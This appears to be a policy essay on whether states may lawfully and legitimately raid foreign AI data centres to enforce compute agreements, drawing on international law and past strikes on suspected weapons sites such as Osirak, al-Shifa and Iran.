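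*Against racing to AGI* (2025) argues that if projects became very resistant to cyberattack and other sabotage, the only threat left would be a ballistic attack, and the situation would be dangerously unstable. Under MAIM, states should therefore avoid hardening their AI projects in ways that look like a drastic escalation. Hendrycks and Khoja also think large data centres give off too much heat to hide easily underground. Avoiding the appearance of escalation is difficult because a laboratory also needs good security against thieves and criminals, and a rival can't easily tell which threat a new defence is for.

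The RAND researchers also called MAIM's threats "unilateral and coercive". Hendrycks and Khoja reply that the bid for dominance is the coercive act and could count as an act of war, and they expect norms to change as governments understand the stakes. *The AGI Rideout Strategy for Reducing Strategic Risk and Promoting Stability* (Frelinger and Mueller, 2026), later co-written by one of the RAND critics, instead recommends making the United States resilient enough to survive advanced AI however it develops, without trying to restrict its pace. This strategy avoids the question of when to strike, but offers little to anyone who believes that superintelligence would be impossible to survive.

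### What the UN Charter allows

Article 2(4) of the UN Charter forbids members to threaten or use force against another state's territory or political independence. In its 1996 opinion on nuclear weapons, the International Court of Justice said that if a use of force would be unlawful, declaring a readiness to carry it out is unlawful too. A government might therefore break the law just by announcing that it would bomb a rival's data centres.

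The Charter's ban on force has two main exceptions, self-defence and action authorised by the Security Council. Article 51 preserves a state's right to defend itself, alone or with others, "if an armed attack occurs". The state must immediately report its actions to the Council. MAIM also fits poorly with this reporting duty, because Hendrycks and Khoja say that sabotage can deter even if nobody knows who did it, and a state that stays anonymous has not reported its actions.

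Training a model on one's own territory is not an armed attack, so a state that wanted to stop it by force would have to argue that an attack was about to follow. The usual test dates from December 1837, when British forces crossed the Niagara River from Canada and burned the *Caroline*, an American steamer that was supplying Canadian rebels. Daniel Webster, the American secretary of state, wrote that Britain had to show a need for self-defence that was "instant, overwhelming, leaving no choice of means, and no moment for deliberation". Britain accepted the test but insisted it had met it. Some lawyers still think Article 51 of the UN Charter requires an attack to have begun, but many accept action against an attack that is imminent in Webster's sense.

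A data centre would be hard to fit into this test. A 90-day training run leaves ample time for deliberation. Even on the last day, the imminent event is the model's completion, and the accuser would still have to show that the other government meant to attack someone with it.

Some governments and lawyers read "imminent" more loosely and ask whether this is the last chance to prevent an attack. That reading suits AI better, because destroying a data centre achieves much less once the model exists and its owner can copy it elsewhere. But it still requires an expected attack, and no state is planning one if the fear is that developers will lose control of their own system.

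Scher and colleagues base their Protective Actions on Article 51 of the UN Charter, and say that the speed and scale of the threat may require pre-emptive self-defence. This is their own interpretation, and it goes well beyond the text. It also conflicts with the practical advice to set red lines early. An early red line gives a state enough time to respond, but the earlier the state strikes, the weaker its claim that an attack was imminent.

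An accuser might instead plead necessity, which can excuse a state for breaking some obligations to avert a grave and imminent peril. The UN's International Law Commission set out the conditions in its 2001 articles on state responsibility. Under those articles, necessity can't excuse breaking the most fundamental rules of international law, and the Commission's examples of those rules include the ban on aggression.

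### What allies can and can't add

Allies can join in a state's self-defence only if that state already has a right to it. The International Court of Justice set the conditions in a 1986 case between Nicaragua and the United States. The United States had armed rebels and mined harbours in Nicaragua, and claimed to be defending El Salvador, Honduras and Costa Rica. The Court held that before allies can use force in a state's defence, that state must have suffered an armed attack, declared itself that it was attacked, and asked for help. The response must also be necessary and proportionate.

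The Court rejected the American claim. Nicaragua may have supplied weapons to rebels in El Salvador, but the Court did not consider that an armed attack, and El Salvador asked for help only long after the American operations began. The Court did not decide whether a state could act against an imminent attack. If supplying weapons to another country's rebels isn't an armed attack, running a forbidden program on one's own computers is even less likely to be one.

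Allied approval alone does not make an unlawful use of force lawful, however many governments give it and however good their evidence is. Under Article 53 of the UN Charter, regional organisations may not take enforcement action without the Security Council's authorisation.

The Security Council has much wider powers. Under Chapter VII of the Charter, it can decide that a situation threatens international peace and authorise force in response, without waiting for an armed attack. A resolution needs nine of the fifteen votes and no veto, so the Council could not authorise force against China or the United States, but it could against a third country. If China and the United States had founded a compute agreement and agreed that a regional power, for example, was breaking it, they would need only to avoid a veto from Britain, France or Russia and find enough other votes to reach nine. The countries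 with the least say in the agreement would therefore be the most exposed to lawful force.

### Could a treaty permit a raid in advance?

A state can invite foreign troops onto its territory, and force it has agreed to is generally lawful, so perhaps the parties to a compute agreement could consent in advance to raids on their own data centres. The MIRI draft comes close to this because its members agree not to treat a proper Protective Action as aggression.

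The African Union's founding treaty gives it a right to intervene in a member state in cases of war crimes, genocide and crimes against humanity. In December 2015 its security council approved a force of 5,000 for Burundi, where political violence was getting worse. Burundi's government said it would treat the troops as invaders, and a month later the leaders of the other member states decided not to send them without the government's agreement.

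A government that sends its air force to protect a data centre is plainly no longer consenting to a raid on it, even if it agreed to one by treaty. In 2005, the International Court of Justice held that the Congo could withdraw its consent to the presence of Ugandan troops without any particular formality. A treaty might make withdrawing consent a breach, but the UN Charter prevails over conflicting treaties, and many lawyers would say that its ban on force applies again as soon as the host objects. Others think a sufficiently precise treaty could bind a state to its earlier consent. The question is unsettled, so a government planning a raid shouldn't assume that earlier consent would make it lawful.

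Advance consent can't cover countries outside the treaty, because a treaty binds only its parties. The MIRI draft permits attacks on non-members and former members, so those attacks would need to fall under one of the UN Charter's exceptions to its ban on force. Yudkowsky's proposal has the same gap, because the country he would bomb never signed.

States could make better use of consent by agreeing to a measure short of a raid, such as switching off chips remotely. The MIRI draft lists remote deactivation as a possible method, which the Executive Council could use on chips whose compliance nobody could verify. An owner that had installed an off switch under a treaty would have little basis for calling its use an invasion. But China or the United States could veto a shutdown of its own chips, and an owner intent on cheating would try to remove the switch first.

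### The data centres attacked in March 2026

Even a state with a lawful reason to fight may attack only the targets that the law of armed conflict allows. That law applies equally to the aggressor and the victim. Until 2026, whether a state could lawfully attack commercial data centres was a fairly theoretical question.

On 28 February 2026 the United States and Israel attacked Iran, and Iran launched drones and missiles at neighbouring states. Just Security's *Iranian Attacks on the Amazon Data Centers* reports that on 1 March Iranian drones hit two Amazon data centres in the United Arab Emirates, starting fires and cutting off banking and food-delivery services. Eleven days later the two sites were still not working normally. Another drone damaged a third Amazon site, in Bahrain, apparently by landing nearby. *AWS in the Cross-Hairs*, by Moffet and Travers, reports that American and Israeli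 forces bombed at least two data centres in Tehran on 5 March.

A building is a lawful target only if it makes an effective contribution to military action, through its nature, location, use or intended use, and destroying it offers a definite military advantage at the time. According to Just Security, a data centre running military AI or processing intelligence would meet both conditions. A contract between its owner and an army would not be enough, because the site itself has to serve the military. Having once trained a military model that now runs elsewhere would not be enough either.

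If there is doubt about a building's military role, the prevailing view is that the attacker must treat it as civilian. Iranian state television said the attacks on Amazon's data centres were meant to identify the centres' role in supporting the enemy's military, but an attacker has to establish that role before it fires. No public evidence shows that any military was using the centres. If no military was using them or about to use them, the strikes were unlawful.

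Most large data centres serve many customers, and lawyers disagree about the legal consequences if one of those customers is an army. The United States and Israel hold that the whole building becomes a military target, and that an attacker needn't weigh the loss of the civilian servers inside it. The International Committee of the Red Cross thinks the attacker must weigh that loss and call off the attack if the expected civilian harm is excessive compared with the military gain. That gain may be small if the army keeps copies of its data elsewhere.

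Moffet and Travers are stricter still, and consider attacks on data centres generally prohibited because a bomb can't hit only the military servers in a shared building. They call the Iranian strikes likely war crimes. They don't have enough information to judge the strikes on Tehran, but think these also risked being indiscriminate. They propose that governments keep military computing in separate buildings, which would also make inspections under a compute agreement easier.

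Neither analysis settles who was entitled to use force in the first place. Just Security deliberately leaves Articles 2(4) and 51 aside, because the law on when a country may use force is separate from the law on how it may fight. A country that is lawfully defending itself can still commit a war crime by bombing a civilian data centre. It could also have started the war illegally even if it bombs only military ones.

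A state that raided a data centre in peacetime would need both a legal ground for using force and, since its first shot would probably start an armed conflict, a lawful target. Breaking a limit on training compute doesn't turn a commercial laboratory into a military one, so the raiding government would have to show that the model was for the other side's armed forces. It would weaken its case if it explained the raid as an attempt to stop a private company from losing control of its AI.

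## Does allied support make a unilateral raid more legitimate?

Allied approval can change how many governments and voters think a raid was right, though it can't make an unlawful raid lawful. What those governments and voters think affects how much the raid hurts the raiding state afterwards, even if that state is a superpower. In 1998 the United States, acting alone, fired missiles at a chemical plant in Sudan. A senior White House official later said in an interview that this had "aggravated bilateral relationships all over the place". The political scientist Alexander Thompson cites the remark in *Coercion Through IOs* (2006), where he asks why powerful states so often seek international organisations' approval for wars they could win without it.

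### What can an ally give?

In April 1986 the United States bombed Libya, which it blamed for an explosion in a West Berlin nightclub. Britain let some of the bombers take off from bases in England. France and Spain refused to let them cross their airspace, so the crews flew thousands of extra kilometres round the coast and through the Strait of Gibraltar. Support from one important ally did not win the United States much backing elsewhere. That November the UN General Assembly condemned the attack by 79 votes to 28, with 33 abstentions.

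Silence is the weakest form of support an ally can give, and the hardest to interpret. A government that says nothing may approve of the raid, may have seen no evidence, or may want to avoid a quarrel. Its silence is stronger evidence of approval if it usually objects to such actions.

A statement of support takes little effort, but it is public, so the government that makes it will share the embarrassment if the accusation turns out to be false. Its main audience is voters and undecided governments.

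Shared intelligence is better evidence that an ally believes the accusation, provided the ally collected it. An ally that repeats what the accuser told it adds no information. For an accusation about AI chips, the most useful allies might be those with their own records. Taiwan could say how many processors its factories had shipped and to whom, and the Netherlands could say which Chinese plants ASML's engineers had serviced. Most help of this kind stays secret, so it reassures other governments more than the public.

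An ally that lends a base or opens its airspace risks retaliation. It also risks legal blame, because the General Assembly's 1974 definition of aggression covers a state that lets another use its territory to attack a third. The target can usually work out where the aircraft came from, so the ally will find it hard to deny its support.

An ally that takes part in a raid puts its own people at risk and shows the target that it faces more than one opponent. But participation is persuasive only if the ally could have refused. When Polish, Hungarian and Bulgarian troops joined the Soviet invasion of Czechoslovakia in 1968, hardly anyone outside the Soviet bloc considered the invasion more legitimate as a result. Romania, also a Soviet ally, made a much bigger impression by staying out and condemning the invasion.

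### Whose approval tells people something?

Thompson's explanation is that seeking an organisation's approval gives others information about a state's intentions. Other leaders worry about what a powerful state is really after. If it takes its case to an organisation it doesn't control, it has to modify its aims, bargain, wait, and let critics watch what it does. A government with a larger secret ambition would be less willing to accept those constraints, so accepting them is a sign of limited aims. Few members of the public have time to study a distant crisis, but they can use the organisation's approval as a shortcut for judging whether the action serves anyone besides the state proposing it. In January 2003, before the Iraq war, two thirds of Canadians said they would believe the UN over the Bush administration if the two disagreed about Iraq's weapons.

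Outsiders can learn from the organisation's approval only if its members want different things. Thompson points out that a coalition of the willing consists of like-minded states by definition, so outsiders learn little from its approval. Terrence Chapman, another political scientist, similarly argues that approval means most when it comes from a body that is reluctant to give it.

Suppose outsiders think an accusation is as likely to be true as false. A close ally would back it 90% of the time if it were true and 70% of the time if it were false. Once that ally has approved, outsiders should think the accusation is true with probability

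0.9 ÷ (0.9 + 0.7) ≈ 56%,

which is barely an improvement. A sceptical state might back a true accusation only 40% of the time and a false one 5% of the time. Its approval raises the probability to 0.4 ÷ 0.45, or about 89%. It would take nine close allies, each judging independently, to persuade outsiders as much as that one sceptic. If all nine relied on the same American briefing, they would add little more than the first one did.

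With refusals, the close ally matters more. Its refusal lowers the probability from 50% to 25%, while the sceptic's lowers it only to 39%. A government planning a raid therefore has a lot to lose if it asks its closest allies for support and they refuse. Barack Obama experienced this in August 2013, when Britain's Parliament voted against joining strikes on Syria over its use of chemical weapons. French opinion hardened against the strikes after the vote, and Obama eventually settled for a deal to remove the weapons.

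Voeten (2005), in *The Political Origins of the UN Security Council's Ability to Legitimize*, offers a more political explanation of why governments since the Gulf War have behaved as if failing to get the Council's approval would harm them. In his account, people want reassurance about what will happen next rather than an impartial judgment, and the Council's approval shows that the great powers have agreed on how far the strongest of them may go. This might explain why governments often make concessions to win a unanimous vote when nine votes and no veto would be enough.

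If Voeten is right, it matters a great deal which state is raided. If the United States and China agreed that a third country was hiding a forbidden training run, their joint approval of a raid would provide this kind of reassurance. If one of them raided the other, there would be no agreement between the great powers, and support from smaller allies couldn't replace it.

Sarah Kreps puts more weight on resources. She argues that the United States seeks partners when an operation will be long and expensive and the threat isn't immediate, and tends to act alone when it is in a hurry or expects to succeed cheaply. Thompson thinks burden-sharing is rarely central for a powerful state. In his judgement, the coalition in the 1991 Gulf War was a significant military burden, and he notes that President George H. W. Bush and his advisers said they had gone to the UN mainly for political advantages.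 Thompson seems a little too dismissive of burden-sharing, because by his own figures other countries paid the United States about $54 billion for that war.

A raid on a data centre would be short and, by military standards, cheap, so on Kreps's account the raiding state would have little reason to look for partners. Outsiders could then rule out one innocent explanation for an ally's absence, that nobody needed its money or troops. An accuser would be asking for support mainly because it wanted to be believed.

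### What have surveys found?

In *The United Nations Security Council and the Rally ’Round the Flag Effect*, Chapman and Reiter (2004) studied how American presidents' approval ratings changed during every militarised interstate dispute involving the United States from 1945 to 2001. Security Council support added up to nine points, after they controlled for other influences. But the Council may be more willing to support actions that would be popular anyway, and a statistical comparison of past disputes can't fully rule that out.

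Experiments deal with this better. The researcher writes versions of a short news story about a military operation that differ in one detail, randomly assigns readers to a version, and asks whether they support the operation. Since the groups are otherwise alike, a difference in their answers should come from that detail.

Johns and Davies (2014), in *Coalitions of the willing?*, gave 2,205 people in Britain a story about sending British troops to defend one country from a larger neighbour. Depending on the version, the operation had the support of the UN, NATO or the United States, or had yet to win significant support, and Britain supplied either 10% or 90% of the troops. Chu (2025), in *Social Cues*, ran experiments in three countries about an American intervention to protect civilians in a civil war, varying which organisations approved of it.

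| Experiment | People | Comparison | Change in support, in points |
|---|---|---|---|
| Johns and Davies, Britain | 2,205 | UN support instead of no significant support | about 12 or 13 |
| Johns and Davies, Britain | 2,205 | Britain sends 10% of the troops instead of 90% | about 12 or 13 |
| Chu, United States | 1,000 | NATO approves, instead of NATO and the Council both opposing | 26 |
| Chu, United States | 1,000 | The Council approves as well as NATO | 4, possibly chance |
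| Chu, Japan | 7,852 | NATO alone approves, instead of both opposing | 16 |
| Chu, Japan | 7,852 | The Council alone approves, instead of both opposing | 7 |
| Chu, Egypt | 1,839 | The Arab League approves instead of opposing | almost 6 |

In the British experiment, allies' verbal backing and their troops had about the same effect on public support. People cared about Britain's share of the force, but it made no significant difference whether Britain sent 1,000 troops or 10,000. They worried about a strong enemy only when Britain would be doing nearly all the fighting. American support alone had no statistically significant effect, and Johns and Davies suspect that the Iraq war had made Britons wary of American-led coalitions.

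Chu's results count against Thompson's argument. If diverse bodies are more persuasive, the Security Council should be more persuasive than NATO, but it was less persuasive in both the United States and Japan. Chu argues that people take cues from the group they identify with, which for Americans and Japanese is the liberal democracies that NATO represents. In another survey, he split 598 Americans into three groups. In one group, which read only that several Western countries approved or disapproved, support moved by about 15 points. In another, which read about the same countries and NATO together, it moved by about 33. Politicians seem to have similar preferences. Of 103 British members of parliament, 47% said they would be more likely to support a humanitarian intervention approved by NATO but not the Council, and 21% preferred the reverse.

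Chu also tested whether NATO's approval raised support by leading readers to expect a low-cost war. He told some readers what the operation would cost, how many lives it would save and that it would involve no ground troops. NATO's approval raised support by about 27 points among them and 26 among the rest. The effect was larger among Americans who saw the main NATO countries as friendly (23 points) than among those who did not (7 points). That comparison is less certain because it used only 408 people, and a gap that wide would appear by chance about one time in twelve.

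These are good reasons to think that close allies matter more to friendly publics than the information theory predicts. But Chu's stories told readers as a fact that armed groups had killed thousands of civilians, so readers did not need an ally to confirm it. If a state were accused of a secret training run, the public would have no pictures of refugees and would have to decide whether to believe the evidence at all. A sceptical state's approval should be most valuable in that situation. An experiment could easily test this by telling half the readers that the accused government denied everything.

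Neither NATO's approval nor the Security Council's had a statistically significant effect in Egypt. A raiding state with NATO's backing might therefore win over Americans and Japanese without changing opinion in much of the world. Outside the alliance, it would do better with support from regional organisations that people there identify with.

Smaller pieces of evidence point in roughly the same direction. In *Let's Get a Second Opinion*, Grieco, Gelpi and colleagues (2011) used survey data and an experiment about a hypothetical American intervention in East Timor to conclude that cues from international institutions affect Americans' support for using force. They liken an institution's endorsement to a second opinion on the president's judgement. Atsushi Tago and Maki Ikeda found that the United States gained support in Japan merely by asking the Security Council for approval, even when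 permanent members then blocked it. In *Multilateral backing key to public support for military operations in Africa*, Rogers de Waal (2021) reported that foreign publics were more willing to contribute to French-led operations that had multilateral approval.

People may also misunderstand what an endorsement means. RUSI's *The Decision to Go to War* describes polling in which 26% of a British sample thought NATO authorisation meant that a majority of UN members had voted for the action. Some of NATO's apparent authority may therefore come from a mistaken belief that the UN has approved. This can't explain all of Chu's results, because his stories gave the Council's position separately.

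These experiments covered troops defending a country or protecting civilians, causes that many people already sympathise with. None covered a raid on a data centre. People might react quite differently to commandos wrecking a foreign company's computers, and even if the effects ran in the same direction, their size would probably differ.

### Kosovo, 1999

By early 1999 Yugoslav and Serbian forces had spent a year fighting Albanian separatists in Kosovo, then a province of Serbia, and had driven hundreds of thousands of civilians from their homes. The Security Council had called the situation a threat to peace but had not authorised force, and Russia and China were expected to veto any resolution that did. NATO started bombing on 24 March without the Council's authorisation. It stopped after 78 days, when Yugoslavia agreed to withdraw its forces from Kosovo.

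NATO decides by consensus, so all nineteen members had to accept the campaign. According to Thompson, the alliance adjusted the details and intensity of the bombing to keep every member's support. Greece accepted the campaign, although polls found that more than nine in ten Greeks opposed it. Austria, a neutral country, closed its airspace to NATO's aircraft because the Security Council hadn't approved the campaign.

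Two days into the bombing, the Council voted 12 to 3 against a Russian-backed draft resolution demanding that it stop. Only China and Namibia joined Russia in supporting the draft. The majority included Brazil, Malaysia, Gabon and Bahrain, none of which belonged to NATO. By Thompson's reasoning, their votes were better evidence of legitimacy than NATO's own approval, though they had only refused to condemn the bombing, not endorsed it.

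The best-known verdict came in 2000 from an independent commission initiated by Sweden's prime minister and led by Richard Goldstone, a South African judge, and Carl Tham, a former Swedish minister. It called the intervention "illegal but legitimate". In its view, the bombing was illegal because the Council had not approved it in advance, but still legitimate because diplomacy had run out and the bombing freed most of Kosovo's people from long oppression.

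The commission based its verdict on what was happening in Kosovo and whether there was another way to stop it, and neither reason has much to do with the number of allies. The agreement of nineteen governments did make it harder to dismiss the war as an American adventure. But a government that raided a data centre with nineteen allies and found only permitted chips would be unlikely to get the same verdict.

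Americans do seem to have been more supportive of interventions that allies backed. Chu finds that 57% supported intervening in Bosnia, which both NATO and the UN Security Council had approved, and 53% supported intervening in Kosovo a few years later with NATO's approval alone. Only 33% supported strikes on Syria in 2013, which neither organisation backed. However, Chu compares only seven such interventions, and they differed in many other ways. For example, only 34% supported intervening in Haiti in 1994, even though the Council had authorised it.

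In Kosovo, NATO also had advantages that an accuser would lack in a dispute over compute. International observers had worked in the province, and reporters could interview refugees at the border. Allied governments had months to decide and could press for changes during the bombing. Allies asked to back a raid would have to decide beforehand, in secret, on evidence that few people could check. They would also have to consider a far more dangerous response if the target were China.

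### Can an alliance license itself?

Russia called the bombing of Yugoslavia aggression and suspended most of its cooperation with NATO. China also condemned it, and grew angrier in May 1999 when American bombs hit its embassy in Belgrade and killed three people. India's representative told the Security Council that governments speaking for half of humanity had objected. In April 2000 ministers of the Non-Aligned Movement, a group of more than 110 mostly developing countries, rejected the "so-called 'right of humanitarian intervention'" as having no basis in the UN Charter. The movement included some governments that had voted against the Russian-backed draft, such as Malaysia and Gabon. Evidently a government could decline to condemn NATO over Kosovo and still refuse to let NATO decide such questions in future.

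The objection is hard to answer because any alliance could claim the same right. Suppose China accused an American laboratory of breaking a compute limit, and Russia, Belarus and North Korea examined the evidence and agreed. Few people in Washington would think this entitled China to sabotage the laboratory.

NATO's defenders would say that democratic governments can refuse, and that voters can punish them for a bad decision. The British vote on Syria shows that this difference is real. The argument is less persuasive to people in other countries, who can't vote in NATO members' elections but might still have to live with the consequences.

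A state that raided a rival's data centre, even with its allies' support, would make it easier for the rival to justify a raid of its own. Germany's foreign minister, Klaus Kinkel, said in 1998 that NATO's decision to threaten force over Kosovo must not become a precedent, but Vladimir Putin cited Kosovo in 2014 to justify annexing Crimea. *The Will and Authority of the Security Council after Iraq* warns that permanent members who act against the law may weaken the Council's authority and affect the rules on the use of force.

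### Making the raider answer for it

In 2004 the philosopher Allen Buchanan and the political scientist Robert Keohane proposed a way to control preventive force, meaning force against a danger that is neither present nor imminent. A secret training run would often be a danger of this sort. Under their scheme, the state that wants to act must answer for its decision both before and after:

1. It presents its evidence and its plans to the Security Council, and agrees to a later review.
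2. If the Council is deadlocked, it can take the case to a coalition of democratic states on the same conditions.
3. After the operation, an impartial commission examines whether the threat was real and the force proportionate.
4. If the claims were unfounded, the state that acted faces penalties, such as compensating the victims. If they were sound, the states that opposed the operation have to help pay for it.

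The penalties are meant to make everyone more honest. Suppose stopping a real violation is worth 1 to a government, and a mistaken raid brings a penalty of 3. A raid is then worthwhile only if the government is at least 75% sure the violation is real, because 0.75 × 1 = 0.25 × 3. If the commission could expose only half of mistaken raids, that threshold would fall to 60%. The penalty for opponents gives them a reason to look at the evidence before voting no.

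The coalition of democracies is the weakest part of the scheme, because it again lets an alliance authorize its own use of force. The later review reduces this problem, since the coalition would know that an outside body would check its judgement. An independent commission would also avoid the veto that weakens reviews of force under the MIRI draft treaty.

It is less clear who would make a great power pay compensation. When the International Court of Justice ruled for Nicaragua in 1986, the United States vetoed a Security Council resolution calling on it to comply, and it never paid. Allies might have more success than a court if they set conditions before helping. A government could require the raiding state to accept a review and pay a deposit towards any compensation before offering its bases or intelligence.

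The commission would also need evidence to examine. If missiles had burned the building down, nobody might ever learn what the chips had been computing, and the raiding state could go on claiming it was right. Allies who wanted an honest review would therefore have reason to insist on cutting the power or seizing the machines instead, so that the logs and saved copies of the model survived.

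## What happened when states raided suspected weapons sites?

A raid to stop a forbidden training run would be more like an attack on a suspected weapons site than like NATO's bombing of Yugoslavia to protect civilians, because the attacker would have to show what was going on inside a building. The table compares six attacks on suspected weapons sites. The last is a full-scale war, which governments judged partly on aims that had little to do with weapons sites.

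| Attack | Evidence shown beforehand | Allied support | Security Council | Programme afterwards | Inspections afterwards |
|---|---|---|---|---|---|
| Osirak, Iraq, 1981 (Israel) | No public proof | None, and the US and Britain condemned it | Unanimous condemnation, no sanctions | Reactor gone, larger secret effort begun | Continued at declared sites only |
| Al-Shifa, Sudan, 1998 (US) | None before, one soil sample described after | Quick public backing from Britain | No action | No sign that one existed | US opposed a UN inquiry |
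| Al-Kibar, Syria, 2007 (Israel) | Photographs, shown privately to the US | US declined to bomb but didn't object | No action | Reactor gone, no known replacement | One visit in 2008, then refusals |
| Chemical sites, Syria, 2018 (US, Britain, France) | Intelligence summaries, published the same day | Three allies took part, NATO approved | Voted down a Russian draft condemning it | Hidden munitions remained | Continued |
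| Iran, June 2025 (Israel, US) | IAEA findings, mostly on old work | G7 backed Israel, France called the US strikes unlawful | No resolution | Enrichment plants wrecked, uranium unaccounted for | None at bombed sites, some elsewhere |
| Iran, from February 2026 (US, Israel) | Claims that inspectors couldn't check | Divided, with Spain refusing its bases | Condemned Iran's strikes on Gulf states | Little change in the IAEA's assessment | Almost entirely at one power plant |

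### Osirak, 1981

On 7 June 1981 eight Israeli F-16s destroyed the Osirak reactor at Tuwaitha, where the IAEA was inspecting Iraq's nuclear fuel. France was building the reactor and had not yet started it up. The bombs killed ten Iraqi soldiers and a French engineer. Israeli Prime Minister Menachem Begin said Iraq intended to make nuclear weapons, and that an attack on a running reactor would have spread radioactive material over Baghdad.

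Israel had complained about the reactor for years but gave its allies no warning of the raid. The head of the IAEA told the Security Council that his inspectors had found no breach. On 19 June the Council unanimously passed Resolution 487, which condemned the attack as a clear violation of the UN Charter and called on Israel to open its nuclear sites to inspectors. The United States voted for it and delayed delivery of some F-16s to Israel until August, but nobody imposed sanctions. Ten years later, after American aircraft had also bombed Tuwaitha, Defense Secretary Dick Cheney gave the general who had commanded Israel's air force a satellite photograph of the ruined reactor with a note of thanks.

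Cheney evidently thought the raid on Iraq's Osirak reactor had worked. Braut-Hegghammer's *Revisiting Osirak*, which draws on new Iraqi sources, found that its effects were mixed. Iraq had no secret nuclear weapons programme before the attack and started one because of it, but losing the reactor forced it to take a harder and slower route. The new programme was grossly inefficient, yet a decade after the raid Iraq was close to being able to build a bomb.

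According to the Modern War Institute's *Operation Opera Redux*, Saddam Hussein committed to a tenfold increase in scientists and money at Tuwaitha, and Iraq had begun weapons work by 1987. The article treats the Osirak attack as an example of what the political scientist Scott Silverstone calls the preventive war paradox, in which an attack succeeds militarily but leaves the attacker less secure in the long run.

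Defenders of the raid reply that it delayed Iraq's progress toward a bomb, and point out that Iraq still had none when it invaded Kuwait in 1990. Braut-Hegghammer's finding about the slower route partly supports them. The length of any delay depends on what Iraq would otherwise have done with the reactor. Critics say the reactor was poorly suited to making plutonium for weapons, and that France would probably have cut off the fuel if it had caught Iraq trying.

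A successful raid could backfire if the government responds by speeding up its work. Suppose a project needs ten years of work at its current pace and has completed four. A raid that destroys everything leaves ten years of work instead of six. If the government then works more than 1.67 times as fast, it finishes sooner than it would have without the raid. Iraq planned to increase its spending by far more than that, but extra spending doesn't necessarily speed up work by the same proportion, and Iraq's programme wasted a lot of money and effort.

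A delay also helps only if other governments use the time. Iraq's programme ended because Iraq invaded Kuwait and lost the war that followed, which nobody could have counted on in 1981. The Belfer Center's *Attacks on Nuclear Infrastructure*, a policy brief from the journal that published Braut-Hegghammer's article, warns that a raid can drive a programme underground and give the attacker a false sense of security. Iraq fits that description, because its secret programme grew while inspectors visited only declared sites.

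### Al-Shifa, 1998

On 7 August 1998 al-Qaeda bombed the American embassies in Kenya and Tanzania, killing 224 people. Thirteen days later the United States fired cruise missiles at the al-Shifa pharmaceutical factory in Khartoum, which it linked to both al-Qaeda and chemical weapons. The missiles destroyed the factory and killed a night watchman.

The main physical evidence was a soil sample that an agent working for the CIA had collected near the factory. A laboratory reported that the sample contained EMPTA, a chemical used in making the nerve agent VX. Chemists hired by the factory's owner tested other samples from the site and found no EMPTA. The factory was one of Sudan's largest suppliers of medicines, though American officials said at first that it made none. In May 1999 the American government released about $24 million of the owner's frozen money rather than defend the freeze in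 court.

These events don't prove that the first sample was false, but nobody outside the American government could retest it. Sudan asked the Security Council to send investigators, and former president Jimmy Carter called for an inquiry. The Clinton administration opposed one, and the Council sent nobody. Washington may have wanted to protect the agent who took the sample, but if it was confident in its evidence, it would also have had good reason to want others to confirm it.

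Britain's prime minister, Tony Blair, supported the attack at once, apparently without any independent test of the soil. Because Britain was such a close ally, other countries could learn very little about the factory from his support. It also couldn't make up for the evidence against the accusation that journalists and chemists found in the following months.

No good evidence has emerged that al-Shifa made chemical weapons, so there was probably no programme for the raid to delay. The number of Sudanese who died for lack of the factory's medicines is disputed, and no reliable count exists. Sudan joined the Chemical Weapons Convention in 1999, which gave international inspectors rights there for the first time, but it is unclear whether the raid influenced that decision.

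### Al-Kibar, 2007

In 2007 Israel obtained photographs taken inside a building at al-Kibar, in the Syrian desert near the Euphrates. They appeared to show a nuclear reactor of the type North Korea had built at Yongbyon. Prime Minister Ehud Olmert showed the evidence to President George W. Bush and asked him to bomb the site. American intelligence agencies were highly confident that it was a reactor, but had little confidence that Syria had a weapons programme, because they had found no plant for extracting plutonium. Bush declined and suggested diplomacy.

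Israel bombed the building on 6 September without announcing it. Olmert's government hoped that if it kept quiet, President Bashar al-Assad could avoid the humiliation of admitting the loss and would not retaliate. Assad mostly acted as it had hoped. Syria complained that Israeli aircraft had entered its airspace, then cleared away the ruins and put up another building. North Korea was one of the few governments that protested, although it had no obvious interest in the site.

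The United States published the photographs in April 2008, more than seven months after Israel's attack. Mohamed ElBaradei, then head of the IAEA, criticised Israel for bombing first and the United States for withholding the evidence while inspectors could still have used it. His inspectors visited once, in June 2008, and found particles of processed uranium. Syria refused to let them return. In May 2011 the agency concluded that the building was very likely a reactor that Syria should have declared. Its Board voted 17 to 6 to report Syria to the Security Council, which took no action.

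The IAEA's finding largely vindicated Israel, but it came nearly four years after the raid. Inspectors could have settled the question in an afternoon if the building had been intact and Syria had let them in. Chellaney (2025), in *Israel's preemptive war could finally push Iran to go nuclear*, writes that the raid delayed Syria's nuclear ambitions without eliminating them. However, no replacement reactor has come to light, and Syria was in civil war from 2011.

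### Syria's chemical sites, 2018

On 14 April 2018 the United States, Britain and France fired 105 missiles at three sites they linked to Syria's chemical weapons. A week earlier, dozens of people had died in an apparent chemical attack on Douma, a town near Damascus. On the day of the strikes, France published a summary of its intelligence. Britain published its legal argument, which rested on humanitarian intervention.

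The attackers had more open allied support than in any of the other five cases. Three permanent members of the Security Council took part, NATO's members endorsed the strikes, and Germany, which did not take part, called them necessary. Russia proposed a Security Council resolution condemning the attack as aggression. Only Russia, China and Bolivia voted for it, with eight members against and four abstaining.

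The main target was the Barzah research centre, where 76 of the missiles landed. OPCW inspectors had visited it twice in 2017 and seen nothing inconsistent with the Chemical Weapons Convention. Syria may have deceived them, or the attackers may have chosen the building because of work done there in earlier years. OPCW inspectors arrived in Syria on the day of the strikes and reached Douma a week later. In 2023, OPCW investigators found reasonable grounds to believe that a Syrian air force helicopter had dropped two cylinders of chlorine there. Russia and Syria rejected that finding.

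The Pentagon said the strikes would set Syria's programme back by years, but acknowledged that some of it remained. Washington accused Syria of using chlorine again in May 2019, and in 2026 Syria's new government declared munitions that Assad had kept without admitting it. Inspections continued throughout, and the strikes seem to have had little effect on them.

### Iran, June 2025

On 12 June 2025 the IAEA's Board found that Iran had breached its safeguards agreement. The breach was Iran's failure to account for uranium traces at undeclared sites, which inspectors had been investigating for years, according to The Straits Times' *IAEA board passes resolution reporting Iran to UN Security Council*. Israel started bombing Iranian nuclear sites on 13 June, and American bombers joined in on 22 June.

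That was weak evidence that Iran was about to build a bomb. In March the American director of national intelligence had told Congress that Iran wasn't building one. During the attack the IAEA's director general, Rafael Grossi, said his inspectors had no proof of a systematic effort to make a weapon. Israel said it had newer intelligence but published little of it.

Iran's stock of uranium was a better reason for alarm. It had enriched 440.9 kg to 60%, a level no other country without nuclear weapons had reached. That amount contained about 265 kg of uranium-235, enough for about ten bombs by the IAEA's measure if Iran enriched it further.

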